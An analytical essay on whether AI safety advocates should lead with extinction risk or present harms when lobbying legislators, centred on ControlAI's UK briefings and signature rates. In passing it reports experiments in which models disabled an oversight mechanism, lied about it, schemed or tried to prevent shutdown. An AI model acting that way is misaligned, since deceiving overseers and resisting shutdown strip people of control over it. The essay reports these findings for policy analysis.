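# Extinction Risk or Present Harms: How AI Safety Advocates Make Their Case to Legislators

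## Two ways to put the case for AI regulation

AI safety advocates press governments to regulate artificial intelligence because they expect it to do great damage otherwise. Many of them think that future systems could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. The lawmakers they meet may know this idea only from films, so advocates have to decide whether to raise it or to begin with harm that AI has already done, such as a chatbot's part in the death of a teenager. They have disagreed about this for years, while making both cases to legislators in Britain, Canada and the United States.

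### One meeting, two openings

In a hypothetical meeting, an adviser from a small nonprofit has forty-five minutes with a legislator who isn't on a technology committee and has used ChatGPT a few times to draft speeches.

Suppose the adviser begins with extinction. She tells the legislator that companies are trying to build machines that outthink people at everything, and that if they succeed before anyone knows how to control such machines, humanity could die out. He will likely reply "How so?", which is the response García Martínez tells other advocates to expect in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, based on her own work briefing British parliamentarians. The adviser then has to prove her claim without a victim to point to. She can cite warnings from eminent scientists, an argument about machines that do not exist yet, and some laboratory results. *International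 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes one such result, in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, produced false statements about what they had done. She is also making a large request, for binding rules on the handful of companies that train the most powerful systems and perhaps a ban on building some systems at all. He objects that this is science fiction, or that the chief executives who warn of extinction are promoting their product to investors.

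Suppose the advocate instead tells the legislator about Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen after using ChatGPT. His family has sued its maker, OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot helped him explore methods. His father told the Senate Judiciary Committee about it in September 2025, at a hearing covered in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. This time the legislator doesn't ask "How so?", because the evidence is a court filing and a parent who can sit in the room. The advocate is also requesting a familiar kind of bill, such as the GUARD Act. According to Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the act would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbots disclose that they are not human, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots urge minors to harm themselves. If the legislator objects, he will ask whether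 the chatbot caused the harm or the children using it were already in distress. He has some grounds for asking, since Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, and no systematic studies that could settle the question.

The second meeting probably goes better, but it may end with a bill that does nothing about the danger that prompted the adviser's visit. A developer could comply fully with a ban on AI companions for minors and still train a system far beyond human ability, as long as it kept that system away from everyone under eighteen. Conversely, rules that bind only the makers of the largest models might never apply to a companion app that runs on a small one.

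### The two framings and what lies between them

The adviser's first opening uses *extinction-risk framing*, which means telling lawmakers openly that AI could cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control, and making that the main reason to act. Her other opening uses *concrete-harms framing*, which leads with harms that have already happened or have identifiable victims, such as deepfakes, fraud or injury to children. The two framings differ in the main reason they give, so an advocate who mentions extinction in passing while asking for a child-safety bill is still using concrete-harms framing.

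Much advocacy falls between these two cases. Some advocates warn of catastrophic misuse, where a person uses AI to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. This is a *catastrophic risk*, meaning mass deaths or very large damage short of extinction. Legislators who find the idea of rogue machines absurd can still accept this argument, because a person causes the harm. Some evidence also supports it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

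The other common way to blend the two cases is to appeal to national security. ControlAI, where García Martínez works, asks British parliamentarians to support its *Campaign Statement*, which opens with expert warnings of extinction and then claims that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* moves from economic obsolescence to lost liberties, security risks and finally extinction. Blending concerns in this way makes a statement easier to sign, but it also makes it harder to tell afterwards which reason a signer accepted.

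*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, not just the many particular tasks at which AI already beats people. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, need only match or exceed people across a wide variety of tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, points out that many leading AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, so advocates can present it as a business plan rather than their own speculation. People keep control of dangerous things mostly by being cleverer than those things. The worry is that if a system were cleverer than everyone and pursued an aim its makers did not intend, they might have no way to stop it.

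*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar test, "no clear path to regaining control". Bengio and colleagues say it would require a system that is able to hide its behaviour, carry out long plans and survive a shutdown, that tends to use these abilities against people's wishes, and that has been deployed where it can do damage. Experts disagree about whether this will happen. Some find even extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never gain these abilities or that monitoring will catch problems in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged existing systems not capable enough, partly because AI agents kept failing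 at long tasks. That reason has since weakened, because agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Loss of control also need not end in extinction, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for outcomes in which people survive but are permanently marginalized.

### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Most later extinction-risk campaigns rely on this sentence.

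The statement made news because of who signed it. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They are two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions that no leader from Meta had. Other signatories included Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US House of Representatives.

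The sentence is deliberately short, at 22 words. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the details of the risk and about what to do. He thought a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 had included a specific request, a six-month pause on developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few of them were from the leading labs.

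The one-sentence statement's breadth limited its use to advocates. It gives no probability or date for extinction, doesn't explain how extinction would happen, and proposes no policy. Someone could sign it and still consistently oppose every AI bill. An advocate can use it to show a legislator that serious people are worried, but has to make the rest of the case separately. The center was fairly open about its modest aim, which was to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts who worried in private see how many others did too. Its press release also called it "crucial" to address the harms people were already feeling, a point that critics of the statement tend to leave out.

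The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presents the statement as a successor to the 2023 sentence. More than 71,000 people have signed the new statement. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the first signatories included Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump.

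### What each framing might cost

Advocates who open with extinction risk and those who open with present harms each predict that the other approach will backfire. Most of these predictions are specific enough to check against what lawmakers later did.

The most common complaint about the extinction argument is that it sounds like science fiction and so makes the advocate less credible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* confirms that people in AI policy often regard loss of control as close to science fiction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for the complaint. It argues that people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. When the paper's messages were tested on 1,063 respondents, risks to jobs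 and to children showed the most power to mobilize people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. This is decent evidence about how to build a mass movement, which was the paper's question, but weaker evidence about how to persuade legislators, who have agreed to a meeting and whose job includes dealing with remote dangers. A better test of a pitch to legislators is whether they then sign, sponsor, vote, or pass the advocate on to a colleague. Their compliments are poor evidence, since García Martínez found parliamentarians far too polite to tell her that a pitch was stupid.

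The *distraction objection* holds that talk of extinction draws attention and political effort away from present harms. In 2023 Roose was already quoting sceptics who worried more about biased and incorrect answers from the systems of the day. As a claim about public concern, the objection has fared badly so far in survey experiments. It could still hold in a legislature, where committee time is scarce and an hour spent on superintelligence can't be spent on fraud. If it does, bills on present harms should stall where legislators take up extinction risk.

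Predictions conflict about which argument would divide the parties. Some advocates fear that talk of extinction will lose support for AI regulation by identifying it with one party or faction. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* argues the opposite, that both parties can agree on guarding against the worst outcomes, much as they fund NASA to track asteroids, and that this agreement will erode if lawmakers start with issues on which they have no such consensus. The 2026 essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with concrete harms, concedes that this approach could also split by party, as American climate politics did. Each side has an encouraging example. The GUARD Act cleared its Senate committee unanimously, and Bannon signed the same statement as Prince Harry. Neither is a floor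 vote on a law that would cost a large company much money, which is where party divisions would show.

The main objection to arguing from concrete harms is that it produces the wrong law, as in the invented meeting. The founder's essay answers that campaigns over narrow harms leave behind practices such as testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, some of which regulators of the most advanced systems would need. The essay fairly calls this overlap its "least proven claim". Anyone can check it by reading the bills to see whether they place any duty on a company whose most dangerous model never interacts with children.

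Leading with concrete harms can also look deceptive. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* bluntly attacks advocates who propose rules because they fear extinction but give lawmakers another reason. It calls the practice dishonest and predicts that it can backfire badly. The charge applies only to advocates who hide a motive. It doesn't apply to a mother who tells a senator she wants chatbots regulated because of what happened to her son, but it may apply to an extinction-focused group that funds the same campaign. The test is whether lawmakers who learn of the group's motive stop trusting it.

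### What else changes when the framing changes

Framing may not be the reason a child-safety bill passes committee easily while a superintelligence bill never gets a hearing. In most real cases, the two bills also differ in three other ways.

One is the *messenger*, the person or body whose authority backs the claim. Bereaved parents were in the room when the Senate committee approved the GUARD Act. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported that some of them had written to senators days earlier that "this issue is not abstract" for them. A lobbyist with the same facts would probably have swayed fewer votes. Extinction warnings come mostly from scientists and from executives with money in AI, and García Martínez doubts that her word would count for much without theirs.

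*The ask*, the specific thing an advocate requests, also varies. A legislator can sign a statement with little effort or risk, but sponsoring a bill uses up staff time and favours, and voting against the party can end a career. A framing that advocates have tried only with easy asks will look more persuasive than it is.

Timing may matter as much as either argument. Trippenbach and colleagues found that public searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement and the first international AI summit that November. Searches picked up in late August 2025, when the press began reporting suicides linked to chatbots. Legislators who met with advocates that September had already been reading the news, whichever argument the advocates made.

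A clean test would keep the messenger, the request and the week the same and assign the opening argument at random. Experimenters can do this, but campaigners almost never do, so differences in messenger, request or timing may also explain their results.

### Westminster and Washington

The country also matters, because a backbencher (an MP with no ministerial or front-bench post) can do much less to act on a conviction than a member of Congress can. García Martínez says British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work. IPSA's *Consultation on the framework for setting MPs' budgets* puts the 2026–27 staffing budget at £276,540 for an MP outside London. The Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2023) lets each member of the US House employ up to eighteen permanent staff and four others, such as interns and part-timers.

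Party discipline is also far tighter in the Commons. An MP who defies a three-line whip, the strictest voting instruction, risks expulsion from the parliamentary party. The Institute for Government's *Whips* cites seven Labour MPs suspended in July 2024 over a single vote. Discipline is looser in the House of Lords. In Congress, leaders rarely punish a member for a vote, according to Petersen's *Parliament and Congress* (2005), which adds that individual House members can influence the agenda to a degree "unheard of in the Commons", where the government sets the agenda. Backbenchers and peers can introduce their own bills, but only 110 of more than 2,500 became law between 2010 and 2024, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. Most bills in Congress fail too. Still, an advocate in Washington can reasonably ask a sympathetic member to write a bill, while at Westminster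 the realistic request is usually for a public statement and some pressure on ministers.

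## How ControlAI presented extinction risk to UK parliamentarians

ControlAI's campaign at Westminster and in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland is the best-documented attempt to use extinction risk to persuade legislators in private meetings. Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with parliamentarians, published accounts of the campaign in May 2025 and in 2026. ControlAI also lists most of the lawmakers who signed its statement, so outsiders can check at least part of the result.

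García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026. Usually accompanied by a colleague, she gave 126 of them to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the devolved legislatures 22%.

### Getting forty-five minutes

At first García Martínez looked for parliamentarians already interested in AI. This helped, but it was slow and reached few people, so she began writing to parliamentarians she didn't know. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She thinks a 45-minute briefing appealed to them because nobody in their office had time to collect the information.

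When she got no answer, she kept writing. She thinks a reply often depends on whose message is at the top of the inbox at the right moment, because parliamentarians receive so much correspondence. Nobody got angry with her, and some people thanked her. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask which colleagues might be interested, and she asked for an introduction if she couldn't reach them herself.

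In her first 70 or so briefings, García Martínez judged 80 to 85% of parliamentarians to be only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of a chatbot. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. Several MPs and their staff said that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks. They may have welcomed ControlAI as much for its novelty as for its argument, and a group that came to talk about fraud might have been just as welcome.

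### The signatories' list

García Martínez compares two ways of raising extinction risk. In Approach 1, the adviser simply asserts that AI poses an extinction risk and, as in the hypothetical meeting, has to defend the claim on her own authority. Scenarios in which an AI escapes its developers' control also sound abrupt to someone who has never heard the reasons for expecting them.

In Approach 2, the adviser reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, but makes no claim of her own about extinction. She shows the parliamentarian the list of names, explains who Hinton and Bengio are, and points out Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Parliamentarians sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is there. If the names surprise or unsettle them, García Martínez says that she felt the same when she saw that the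 people building the technology had signed, and that she wondered what was worrying them. She then uses that question to introduce the rest of the briefing.

Both approaches use extinction-risk framing, and the adviser says "extinction" about equally early in each, but they differ in who the warning comes from. With Approach 1, the parliamentarian has to judge whether AI could kill everyone, which few MPs are equipped to do in an afternoon, while with Approach 2 he only has to accept that these people signed the sentence and wonder why. García Martínez's preference for Approach 2 is believable, but she bases it on her own experience and doesn't give separate signing rates for the two.

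Hinton and Hassabis also happened to each win a Nobel Prize in October 2024, just as the campaign was starting. This made the list a stronger opening for advisers than it would have been a year earlier.

Relying on authority has its own difficulties. Some parliamentarians objected that the executives were courting investors. García Martínez answers that Hinton and Bengio issued the same warning, that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees of AI companies were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out. This is a good reply to the charge of insincerity, but it doesn't show that the warning is correct, and a list of signatories doesn't show how many experts disagree.

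She could also cite official sources on loss of control: the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the Singapore Consensus, and a speech that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, gave at the 2025 Munich Security Conference. Kyle said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Because he was a Labour minister, a Labour backbencher could repeat this with little risk.

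### From the list to the ask

Once the parliamentarian wants to know why experts are worried, García Martínez explains how developers make AI systems. Her favourite line is that AI is "grown, not built", which she takes from *The Compendium*, a 2024 text by Connor Leahy and others. Engineers write ordinary software line by line and broadly understand how it works, but they train a neural network on large amounts of data and can learn little about how it produces its answers by looking inside it. She quotes Amodei's remark on a podcast that people now understand "maybe" 3% of how these systems work. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so. She adds that companies are building both tools and agents, which act with little human instruction.

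She brings up scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues an aim its developers did not intend, only after this. Her main example in 2025 was *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a 2024 paper from Apollo Research. She could show a video of its main results, under two minutes long, or a *Times* article about ChatGPT's attempts to prevent its own shutdown. She tells people who assume a system must be conscious or evil to scheme that it only has to work out, correctly, that its developers' preferred strategy isn't the best one for its own long-term goals.

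Experiments of this kind show what models can do in situations that researchers have set up. Connecting these results to human extinction takes much more argument, and García Martínez acknowledges that an adviser can easily lose listeners along the way. She advises against jargon and dense technical detail because parliamentarians who support a campaign will have to explain it to constituents and colleagues. If they can't repeat the argument, they will be reluctant to speak about it.

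García Martínez next compares AI with other dangerous industries in the briefing. She argues that AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors, that those sectors have to meet strict safety standards, and that AI therefore should too. Engineers must prove that a bridge can bear several times its maximum expected load, drug companies have to run trials before they sell a medicine, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. An opponent has to argue either that those standards are excessive or that AI is different. She keeps the examples short so that the meeting stays focused on AI.

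This is probably the easiest part of the briefing to accept, and it doesn't depend on extinction. A legislator worried about deepfakes or unreliable chatbots could sign the statement because they agree that AI companies should prove their products safe, without thinking further about superintelligence. The analogy is also more radical than it sounds. Engineers know how to test a bridge, but ControlAI believes that nobody can make superintelligence safe, so requiring proof of safety would in practice forbid it.

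García Martínez also brings evidence that voters care. ControlAI commissioned a YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. According to TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. Only 9% trusted tech chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) adds that 75% would prohibit AI that could break out of its environment and 63% would prohibit AI that could improve itself. García Martínez found that parliamentarians generally received the poll well, though some cared about polls more than others.

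These figures measure support for rules, which people can want without expecting extinction. ControlAI's earlier polling even offers some encouragement to advocates who prefer to focus on concrete harms. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) found that 86% supported a ban on deepfakes and 5% opposed it, while a smaller majority, 60%, wanted public policy to prevent AI from gaining superhuman abilities.

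García Martínez also takes recent newspaper articles along, and parliamentarians often ask to keep them. Some objections rested on unstated beliefs. One parliamentarian said that a company's board would stop an AI system that posed unacceptable risks, because that was what boards were for. García Martínez suggests gently asking whether boards always prevent harm. Other parliamentarians were defeatist, and one asked how anyone could manage such powerful AI when governments hadn't managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. She treats this as a reason for lawmakers to act before a technology is released, since people can't uninvent it afterwards. She finds that the familiar harms of social media have helped some parliamentarians see why early action matters.

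The briefing ends with a request, which for most of the campaign was to sign ControlAI's statement. García Martínez learned to mention it earlier after one parliamentarian stopped her halfway through an explanation and complained that they could go home very aware of the problem and still not know what to do about it.

### Keeping the word "extinction"

ControlAI showed its draft statement to several MPs and staffers before the campaign had any momentum. They all told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". She found this discouraging, and at times she believed them.

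She kept the word anyway, partly because leading experts had used it to describe the scale of the risk, and she didn't think she knew better or want to change their message. She was also wary of acting on so little evidence. When someone criticises her pitch, she asks how many others have said the same thing, and she requires far more evidence to change a core message than a detail. She argues that early feedback is scarce and noisy, and that a campaign that gives in to all of it can lose its original message. She keeps about 80% of a pitch stable and experiments with the other 20%, often on staffers, who ask more questions than their bosses and are more candid about what they don't understand.

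More than 100 parliamentarians later signed, so the advisers' prediction was wrong. But that prediction was extreme, and the result doesn't rule out the more careful prediction that the word "extinction" would reduce the number of signatures. ControlAI never circulated a version without the word, so nobody knows how many parliamentarians would have signed one.

### What a signature shows

The full statement has four sentences. In the first, ControlAI reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and AI executives want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. In the second, it credits specialised AI with boosting growth, innovation and public services. In the third, it claims that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the last, ControlAI says that Britain can have the benefits and limit the risks if it keeps its promise to introduce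 binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

In its statement, ControlAI mentions extinction only when accurately reporting what other people have said, so a signatory who thinks Hinton is badly mistaken could still honestly sign that part. ControlAI makes the claim about security in its own voice, so signatories commit themselves to it. That claim is also very firm, using "would" where a cautious author would write "could".

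The request is also mild, since it is for regulation rather than a ban, and the promise in question was made by Labour itself. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) notes that Labour's 2024 election manifesto committed the party to "binding regulation" of a handful of companies. TIME reported in February 2025 that the Labour government had repeatedly delayed its AI bill. Labour MPs who signed were therefore asking ministers to keep the party's promise, while Conservatives who signed could criticise the government for not having kept it.

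A signature therefore shows that a lawmaker regards superintelligence as a security threat, wants binding rules, and is willing to be publicly associated with the word "extinction". That willingness has some significance, because the early advisers were sure no lawmaker would show it. But a signature doesn't show that the lawmaker thinks extinction is likely or supports a prohibition.

ControlAI has described the signatures in several ways. Its *2025 Impact report* presents the signatories as a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat, which fits the statement's text well. García Martínez wrote in 2025 that the signatories had acknowledged "the concern" that AI poses an extinction risk, which is also fair. ControlAI's homepage, *Superintelligent AI*, is less precise. It describes more than 125 British lawmakers as supporters of a campaign "on preventing extinction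 risk from AI", below a headline about prohibiting superintelligence, so a visitor could easily conclude that all of them had endorsed a ban. ControlAI did start asking for a ban once parliamentarians knew the subject better. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers called for one in September 2026, but this was a different question from the one in the statement.

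Some signatories do accept the stronger claim. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, wrote in an endorsement for ControlAI that the risks of superintelligence could be "catastrophic—even existential". Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, gave more mixed reasons. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that companies were racing towards something they admitted could threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development, and she defined success as serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of the security threat, and "guardrails". Her reasons are all consistent with the statement, which supports useful AI.

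The signatories come from across the political spectrum. ControlAI lists John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative, along with Greens, Liberal Democrats and Scottish and Welsh nationalists. García Martínez had expected meetings with different parties to feel quite different, but they mostly didn't. A parliamentarian's background mattered more, for instance a degree in computer science, an interest in environmental problems that need countries to cooperate, or a child who worked in technology. The extinction argument did not visibly polarize British parliamentarians by party, at least when they were only asked for a signature.

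### One in three, then one in two

ControlAI's figures for how often a briefing leads to a signature have risen over time. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met and asked had signed. ControlAI's executive director Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), put the figure at about one in two. Two members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, reported a rate of about 48.5% as of May 2026 (lgonza, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*). By then ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff worked on the British campaign.

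The 48.5% leaves out lawmakers who supported the campaign before their meeting, and those who signed by email or before the briefing began. This is the right way to measure a briefing's effect, but it means that briefings can't account for all 125 supporters. If ControlAI held about 160 meetings and a little under half produced a new supporter, then no more than about 80 supporters came from briefings. About 45 must have signed some other way, and lgonza credits emails from constituents with only five to ten of them.

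According to García Martínez, the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because no colleague had signed before them and they felt more exposed. From ten to about 40 or 50, the number of supporters rose steadily as ControlAI held more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and lawmakers found it easier to sign when they saw people they trusted on the list.

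The same process probably pushed up the success rate of the briefings. About two dozen of the first 70 lawmakers signed, or one in three. To reach nearly half overall, ControlAI must have persuaded about 60% of the people it briefed after May 2025, assuming it calculated both rates the same way and few of the early doubters changed their minds later. The statement stayed the same throughout, with "extinction" in its first sentence, so its wording can't explain why the success rate nearly doubled. By then García Martínez had a better pitch, a long list of colleagues' names to show, more introductions, and a steady supply of alarming news. She mentions the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to doubt existing law and look into AI more closely, and so helped fill her meetings about extinction risk.

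She also wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". This may be true of speeches and questions in Parliament, but the rate of new signatures fell. TIME counted 16 signatories on 6 February 2025, and the total passed 100 in December 2025, a gain of about eight a month. It reached 125 on 5 May 2026, a gain of about five a month, and in late July Ahmed was still reporting "more than 125". By then ControlAI had turned to harder requests, and had perhaps already found most of the people who were easy to persuade.

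The length of the campaign is uncertain because sources disagree on when it began. García Martínez says in one place that ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024, and in another that systematic briefing began in November. Miotti and lgonza both give December as the start. If September is right, lgonza's sixteen months would become about twenty, and annual rates based on that figure would fall by a fifth.

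A bigger problem is that lawmakers who accepted a 45-minute meeting with a group called ControlAI were likely to be more curious about the dangers of AI than those who ignored several emails. Miotti says that ControlAI started with cold outreach to all British lawmakers. If so, only a small minority of them had a briefing, and half of that minority signed. The conversion rate is useful to an advocate who has secured a meeting and wants to know how it might go, but multiplying it by the 650 seats in the Commons to predict 315 signatures would be a mistake.

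### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author tried to find out whether 125 signatures in sixteen months is impressive by British standards. They compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient of them. They are open about their conflict of interest. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community and belong to it, ControlAI commented on the draft, and much of the data came from ControlAI. The post ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but it is a good reason to redo the sums, which the post fortunately makes possible.

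Five of the eight are poor matches. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. Results UK, a development charity, counts members of the all-party groups it helps to run. The Conservative Environment Network asks only Conservative MPs to affiliate with broad principles, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group consists of Conservative MPs who wrote open letters. The other three campaigns gathered individual endorsements from members of the national Parliament. Zero Hour seeks support for a climate and nature bill. The People's Pledge campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, sought a binding climate law.

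The post's headline rate is 94 parliamentarians a year for ControlAI and 45 for Zero Hour. But ControlAI's figure includes members of the devolved legislatures, while Zero Hour's includes only MPs and peers. In Westminster alone, ControlAI gained 93 signatories in sixteen months, or about 70 a year, which is still well above Zero Hour's rate. The comparison changes again if only MPs are counted. ControlAI's Westminster signatories are almost equally divided between the two houses, according to the post, so about 46 are MPs.

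| Campaign | Supporters at Westminster | Period | All Westminster, per year | MPs only, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93, about half of them MPs | 16 months | about 70 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | about 5.5 years | about 45 | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | about 118 | about 118 |

ControlAI and Zero Hour recruited MPs at the same rate. ControlAI was faster overall only because of the House of Lords, where it gained about 35 supporters a year and Zero Hour about 10. Peers have no constituents and no seat to lose, so they risk less by signing. Zero Hour's average covers a much longer period, including years when it had presumably already signed up its easiest supporters, so it understates how fast the campaign recruited at first. Zero Hour also asks MPs to back a particular bill, while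 ControlAI's statement names no bill and asks the government to keep its word. lgonza rates both requests as "high" in commitment, which seems generous to ControlAI.

The claim about efficiency is weaker still. lgonza divides 94 by three staff to get about 31 parliamentarians per staff member per year, and presents this as higher than Zero Hour's figure. Counting only the Westminster names lowers ControlAI's figure to about 23. The post estimates that Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament, so Zero Hour's figure could be anywhere from 22 to 45. Zero Hour also had 75,000 registered supporters helping it, whom a count of parliamentary staff leaves out.

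The post also gives ControlAI's sign-up rate as 8.9% of all parliamentarians, compared with the Palestine Solidarity Campaign's 6.8% of councillors. lgonza doesn't say how many parliamentarians there are, but 125 is 8.9% of about 1,400, which is close to the membership of the Commons and Lords without the devolved legislatures. The 32 devolved signatories therefore seem to be in the numerator but not the denominator. The 93 Westminster signatories are about 6.6% of 1,400. If the total also includes the 279 seats that the three devolved legislatures had in early May 2026, all 125 signatories make up about 7.4%. Both shares are respectable for a small organisation and close to the 6.8% for councillors.

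lgonza's post claims that ControlAI started with none of the advantages the other campaigns had, including famous early supporters, founders with political connections, existing relationships and favourable public opinion. ControlAI certainly had no early supporter as prominent as Boris Johnson, who joined the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch. It also raised an issue that most parliamentarians had never considered, while the climate campaigners could build on years of debate. The raw rates don't account for these disadvantages, so they understate what ControlAI achieved.

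But lgonza applies the test for public opinion unevenly. The post credits the People's Pledge with a head start because a YouGov poll had found 61% support for a referendum before the campaign began. ControlAI's YouGov poll had found 60% support for an international ban on smarter-than-human AI in October 2023, about a year before the first briefings. Eurosceptic voters had surely thought harder about their answer, and newspapers had kept the subject in the news for decades. Still, ControlAI's advisers could tell MPs that most of the public supported a ban, which gave them some head start too.

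lgonza concedes that signatures are not policy, and that some parliamentarians might have reached the same view without a briefing. The concession about policy matters most in comparison with the Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. Signatures can also vanish at an election. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 at the general election of 2024. ControlAI's total of 125 dates from two days before the Scottish and Welsh elections of May 2026, and on ControlAI's public list, 25 of the 32 devolved signatories belonged to the legislatures facing election.

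### ControlAI's earlier campaign on deepfakes

The eight campaigns were about climate, Europe, Palestine and overseas development, so they don't show an advocate choosing between framings how many signatures ControlAI could have won by leading with a present harm. The closest evidence comes from ControlAI's own history, and lgonza leaves it out.

Before it took extinction risk to Parliament, ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes. It asked lawmakers to endorse a statement that "Deepfakes must be banned" because of sexual imagery, fraud and damage to democracy. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 British legislators backed the policy between December 2023 and June 2024, a period of at most seven months. García Martínez's one-in-three rate implies that about seven months into the extinction campaign, in mid-May 2025, about two dozen lawmakers had signed after a meeting,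 plus any who had signed without one.

By this rough measure, the deepfake campaign gathered names more than twice as fast as the extinction-risk campaign. Its request was arguably tougher, since ControlAI wanted a ban and legal liability for everyone from the producers of deepfake technology to the people who spread the results. ControlAI was also less well known then. But the two campaigns are hard to compare, because ControlAI doesn't say how many people worked on the deepfake campaign or how many lawmakers they approached. It was also addressing a different House of Commons, in its last months before a general election. Deepfakes were already in the news, and hardly anyone in politics wanted to defend them. The law ControlAI sought on deepfakes also would not have restricted superintelligence.

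ControlAI's deepfake campaign did leave it with supporters in Parliament. García Martínez and lgonza both say that the extinction campaign began without contacts there. Yet 22 of the 120 lawmakers on ControlAI's public list for superintelligence, nearly one in five, also appear on its list of supporters for a deepfake statement, even though the 2024 election had removed some of the earlier signatories from the Commons. The 22 include Lord Browne, Baroness Kidron, John McDonnell and Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later proposed the superintelligence ban. García Martínez may well have had to introduce herself to all of them, but they had signed a ControlAI statement about a harm with living victims before they signed one that mentioned extinction.

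## What British and Canadian lawmakers did after the briefings

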